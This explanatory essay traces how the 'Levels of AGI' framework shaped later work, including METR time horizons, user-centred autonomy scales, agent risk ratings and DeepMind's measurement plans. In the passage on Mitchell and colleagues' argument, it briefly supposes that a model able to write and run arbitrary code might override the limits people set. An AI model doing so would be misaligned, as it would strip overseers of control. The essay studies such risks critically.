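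In November 2026, the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times, or grow roughly 100-fold, in the two years a regulator might take to write a rule for AI in accounting. When the rule took effect, the horizon would be about 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

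The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Margondai and colleagues use METR's earlier estimate of seven months, which would give only 3.4 doublings in two years, or an elevenfold increase. A regulator using that estimate would expect a horizon of about 290 hours instead of 2,700.

An accountant would also have little use for a system that fails half the time. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord, who found that METR's earlier data fit a simple model in which a system is equally likely to fail at any point in a task. On that model, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 2 to the power of −*t*/*h*, where *h* is the time horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, a system would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. If the horizon had grown a hundredfold by the time the regulator finished, the same standard would allow tasks of about 40 hours,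 or a full working week.

This would affect some rules more than others. Requiring companies to tell customers that they are talking to a machine would make as much sense after two years as before, but a rule that an accountant must check each step of the system's work might become unworkable once the system did a week's work at a time.

None of this measures societal change. METR tests models mostly on software tasks, and its figure would rise just as fast if nobody outside the laboratory used them. Accounting firms must still buy the system, connect it to their records and decide who is liable for its mistakes. A hundredfold increase in task length might transform the profession, or make little difference if liability law requires a human to sign every page. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report, makes a similar distinction, offering a formal measure of progress in AI capability but treating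 the measurement of societal progress as far beyond its scope.

### Whether the levels arrived in order

The autonomy table suggests that AI would spread first as a consultant, then as a collaborator, and then as an autonomous agent. In the September 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues still listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked".

OpenAI launched personal AI agents called Dots in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases without waiting for a request, using whatever accounts the user connects. Meta offers a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's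 *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

Level 5 requires that a product can be trusted without constant oversight, and according to the table, its underlying models should be Exceptional at most cognitive tasks. Sales and sign-ups don't show that Dots or Muse meets either condition. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization, but those are only two kinds of task.

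The level also depends on what the user asks for. Someone might have a Dot summarize their email (Level 2), plan a holiday with it (Level 3) and let it rebook a canceled flight overnight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the user's role. A user who must agree to the new flight is an "approver", while one who finds out in the morning is an "observer". The first arrangement is close to Morris and colleagues' Level 4, where the AI leads and a human gives guidance. The second resembles Level 5, though the agent may not be reliable enough for that level. Dots and Muse fit Level 4 best for most errands, but some users already treat them as Level 5.

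The levels have overlapped much more than the framework's table suggests. People were using companion apps such as Replika before ChatGPT was released. AI consultants spread from late 2022, and agents reached millions of people while many institutions were still deciding how to handle AI consultants.

This overlap makes it hard to attribute the changes since 2023 to collaboration. A company that hires fewer junior programmers may be using AI as a consultant that generates code for senior staff or as an agent that does whole tasks, and employment figures don't distinguish the two. STOC's difficulty looks even less like collaboration, because its committee was worried about authors who don't understand their own papers, and such authors are hardly equal partners with the AI.

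## How the framework was received and used

Writers who covered Levels of AGI mostly focused on its capability scale. One early news report, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, took its headline from that scale and gave most of its space to the nine definitions of AGI and the six principles that Morris and colleagues drew from them. It covered the autonomy levels in a few sentences and mentioned only one risk, the Level 5 concentration of power in an AI system that isn't fully aligned with human needs. This merged two risks that the original table lists separately, concentration of power and misalignment. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT ranked 1 out of 5 but left out the warning about rapid societal change that came with the next rank.

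METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on definitions of AGI and its possible effects, also cites the framework's capability levels. For risks, it cites the International AI Safety Report, which sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The briefing's own scenarios cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. It discusses employment separately and leaves the effects open, saying they depend on how fast capabilities advance, how quickly firms adopt them and what regulators allow.

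METR uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do almost any non-physical job as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. Such AI would be much more capable than Competent AGI. If Morris and colleagues are right about Competent AGI, society would already be changing rapidly by the time METR's version arrived.

The briefing also mentions "transformative AI", a term for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. That definition includes societal change, whereas Morris and colleagues defined levels by what a system can do and then predicted how one of those levels might affect society. Their approach at least allows advance warning, since nobody can be sure that an AI system is transformative until the transformation is well under way.

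The capability scale has also drawn criticism. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate AI agents, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel thought it too crude to call every system either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead proposed five degrees of generality, from mastering a single task, such as one game, to handling every kind of cognitive task that people do.

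This matters for societal change because a model that is excellent at accounting, translation and graphic design but poor at everything else could upend three professions at once without counting as Competent AGI. It would be a long way from matching skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, but it wouldn't be narrow in any ordinary sense either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's middle degree, mastery of several different domains, describes it much better.

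### Which risks later writers kept

Lassiter and Bent also repeat some of the risks in the autonomy table, with one main example for each of the first four levels. At Level 1, people who rely on AI writing tools may lose their grammar and spelling skills. The Level 2 example is targeted manipulation, for instance through recommender systems and advertising. For Level 3 they mention parasocial relationships with digital companions but leave out rapid societal change. The Level 4 example is mass labor displacement.

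Lassiter and Bent don't explain why they left out rapid societal change, and with so few examples per level they had to omit something. Their wording may partly explain the choice. For the first three levels, they describe what could happen to "people interacting with" an AI system. Someone who talks to a companion every night risks becoming attached to it, but nobody causes rapid societal change by using a chatbot, and the change would also affect people who never use one. Mass labor displacement doesn't fit that wording either, and Lassiter and Bent stop referring to individual users when they discuss it.

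*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and classification of AI risks, puts the nearest equivalents of the two Level 3 risks in different domains. The fifth domain includes over-reliance on AI that weakens people's social ties, alongside the loss of human agency. The sixth covers wider problems such as concentrated power, inequality, competition between AI developers, and "governance failure", where regulation and oversight "fail to keep pace with AI development".

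Governance failure is probably the closest match to rapid societal change, but it shifts attention from the change to the institutions that respond too slowly. That makes the risk easier to act on, because a legislature can hire more inspectors or shorten its consultations but would have little idea where to begin if warned only that society is changing too fast. Governance failure is also a narrower category, since parents, employers and professional bodies can fall behind even if the regulator is doing its job well.

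The Decoder, METR, and Lassiter and Bent don't discuss the "rapid societal change" entry. This doesn't show that they disagreed with it. Morris and colleagues never defined the phrase, so other writers had little to adopt or dispute.

### Autonomy as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington kept the idea of autonomy levels but centered them on the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without the user's involvement. They name each level after what the user does, whereas Morris and colleagues had named theirs after what the AI does.

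| Level | The AI's role (2023 scale) | The user's role (2025 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent leads |
| 4 | Expert | Approver: signs off on important actions and removes obstacles |
| 5 | Agent | Observer: monitors the agent and can only switch it off |

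"Consultant" and "collaborator" have swapped places because the consultant is the AI in the 2023 scale and the human in the 2025 scale. Levels with the same number also don't match in the relationships they describe. In the 2025 scale, an operator's agent mostly waits to be called on, which covers much of what Morris and colleagues split between tools and consultants. Collaboration means roughly the same thing in both scales but comes one level earlier in the 2025 scale. Applying the 2023 scale's Level 3 risks to Level 3 of the 2025 scale would therefore attach them to an agent that does most of the planning and work itself.

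Lassiter and Bent list two more scales, which add to the confusion when a writer says "Level 3 autonomy" without naming the scale. At Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's third level, a system does most tasks independently but needs a human for critical decisions. The third of four categories from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, covers systems that act on their own unless a human steps in to stop them.

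Feng and colleagues show how the same agent could work at every level. It keeps the same model, tools and computer, and the user always asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis, and can take over any part of the agent's work. When the user is an approver, the agent chooses the sources and datasets itself, and interrupts only when it needs something like a password or has to confirm the format of the final report.

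Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something a developer can choose separately from capability. For example, a very capable agent can check with its user before each step, and a weak one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task. But they read earlier frameworks, including Levels of AGI, as suggesting that powerful capabilities are useful only at higher levels of autonomy. That reading is a little unfair to Morris and colleagues, who wrote that people might prefer less autonomy for some tasks even when they have highly capable AI.

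The bigger difference is that Feng and colleagues drop the capability thresholds. In Levels of AGI, collaboration becomes likely with Competent AGI, which best explains why rapid societal change appears at Level 3. Without the thresholds, there is no particular reason to expect society to change when agents become collaborators. The new framework also has no list of risks. It gives the controls each level needs, such as a way for the user and the agent to hand work back and forth, and the design questions that remain open.

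Feng and colleagues worry about harm to society, including people gradually losing skills, critical thinking and influence, but they see collaboration as a partial remedy. An agent that leaves some of the work to its user can help the user learn, much as a language student learns more by writing sentences than by asking for a translation. Morris and colleagues listed collaboration as a source of risk. The two views could both be right. Students might keep their skills because their AI partners make them write the difficult paragraphs, but widespread use of such partners could still force schools to change how they teach.

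Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate. A government agency or another outside body would issue them after testing the agent. In the test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen score, a user gives it a little help, such as approving or rejecting actions, and then more help each round until it reaches that score. The least help it needs determines its level. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or its setting.

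A hospital could use such a certificate to learn how closely its staff must work with an agent. The certificate wouldn't cover how many people would use the agent. A certifier could correctly approve an agent as a collaborator without considering how hiring or education would change if ten million people used it.

### From autonomy to risk ratings

The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng and colleagues' newer levels as part of a risk rating for agents that organizations build for themselves. It cites Levels of AGI only as background. It rates Levels 1 and 2 as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium, and Level 5 as high. Collaboration, where Morris and colleagues placed rapid societal change, therefore gets the lowest risk rating for autonomy.

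An organization using ARC also gives the agent a score from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, such as the sensitivity of its data and whether people can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, a rule Liu and colleagues chose so that averaging couldn't hide a serious danger. Suppose an accounting firm builds an assistant that works alongside its staff. It scores 3 on memory, because it keeps what it learns over the long term, and 1 on the other eleven dimensions. Its average is only about 1.17, but the assistant is still high-risk.

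A companion app with a long memory would get the same high rating, although none of the twelve dimensions concerns attachment. One dimension, "blast radius", measures how many people an agent could affect, which the autonomy table leaves out. An agent that could harm only one user scores 1, and one that could harm a whole company or the public scores 3.

ARC rates one agent at a time. If a thousand accounting firms each install a low-risk assistant and stop hiring trainees, every rating may be correct even though young people lose their usual way into the profession. ARC's recommended controls include activity logs, stronger monitoring, kill switches and outside validation. A firm can arrange these for its own agents, but they would not give the profession more time to adjust.

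In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face argue that developers shouldn't build the most autonomous agents. They rate agents on five levels, based on how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and then which steps to take, and at the highest it writes and runs new code.

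Mitchell and colleagues argue that people face more risk as they give up more control. If a model only answers questions, a factual error may only produce a bad answer. If it also chooses tools, the same error can lead it to use the wrong one, and over many steps one mistake leads to others. A model that can write and run any code might even override the limits people have set. They think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

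Their own analysis is less clear-cut for the harms closest to Level 3. They discuss job loss under "assistiveness", where greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks. An agent might help a blind person get around, or it might replace an employee. They treat the risks of humanlike AI as inherent, meaning present at every level of autonomy. People could therefore become attached to AI before Level 3, and restricting autonomy wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

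Feng and colleagues give another reason to doubt that risk rises steadily with autonomy. Suppose one agent can make money on its own and another needs its user to click "approve" first. A safety test might count only the first as dangerous, but the two are about equally risky if the user approves everything. Feng and colleagues also think fully autonomous agents may be justified in closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world.

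A ban on full autonomy would do little about rapid societal change. Morris and colleagues expected that change to come from Competent AGI, which people could use as a collaborator without letting it act alone. Companies could still sell such collaborators to everyone under the ban.

### Later work at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's researchers have since done more to develop the capability scale than the risk table. In February 2025, Morris set out a research agenda for human-computer interaction as AI approaches AGI, in the magazine *ACM Interactions*. It covers new interfaces and devices and better ways to design and test AI systems, and one aim is to understand how to reduce harm. Such research could help designers make companion apps that encourage less attachment, but it is harder to see how a better interface would slow change across a whole society.

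In April, Google (2025) announced the technical safety plan by Shah and colleagues, writing that AGI "could be here within the coming years". The plan uses the capability levels to specify which systems it covers, but leaves structural risks such as rapid societal change to others, who may not have long to prepare if Google is right about the timing.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris, Dafoe and Legg, address how to measure a system's level, a problem the original framework left open. They call Levels of AGI "a first step" and divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Researchers would test an AI system on each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. This would produce a profile of the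 system's strengths and weaknesses instead of a single rank.

The new measure doesn't translate directly into a capability level because it uses a different comparison group. Levels of AGI compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. A system might beat half of that sample at memory and reasoning and still prepare company accounts worse than the median accountant. Its profile therefore wouldn't show whether it had reached Competent AGI, the level at which Morris and colleagues expected society to start changing quickly.

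A profile can also reveal a weakness without showing how much it matters. Suppose a system outperforms 95% of people on nine faculties but only 30% on social cognition. It would probably be frustrating to work with, but it might still take over a lot of office work that needs little social understanding. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how each faculty relates to real-world performance. They suggest separate tests of AI systems in actual use, which could help predict economic effects.

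Burnell and colleagues also found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition and social cognition. These faculties overlap with what Morris and colleagues thought a good AI collaborator would need, such as knowing when to ask for help and understanding what the other person knows. So in March 2026 researchers still lacked good tests for some of the abilities that matter most at Level 3, though Burnell and colleagues were working with academics to build them.

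Burnell and colleagues make one change that brings the capability scale closer to everyday use. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because a test of the model alone may not show how well the product works. The same model could therefore score differently once a company has given it web search or a way to run code. Still, the main text of their paper doesn't include the autonomy levels or the table of risks, so it develops the framework's account of what AI can do but not its account of AI's effects.

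*From AGI to ASI* comes closer to addressing societal change, though it doesn't try to measure it. It bases its idea of AI progress on a score devised by Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which represents a system's expected performance across all computable tasks. It regards the idea of steady advance as misleading for society, where political "actions and reactions pushing against each other" produce a temporary balance.

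Rapid societal change could be defined more precisely as change that comes too fast for people to settle into new routines. For example, when students start using AI to write essays, a university might bring in oral exams, and students might then use AI to rehearse their answers. Students and lecturers would normally settle into a new routine after a few rounds of this, but they couldn't if more capable models kept arriving first.
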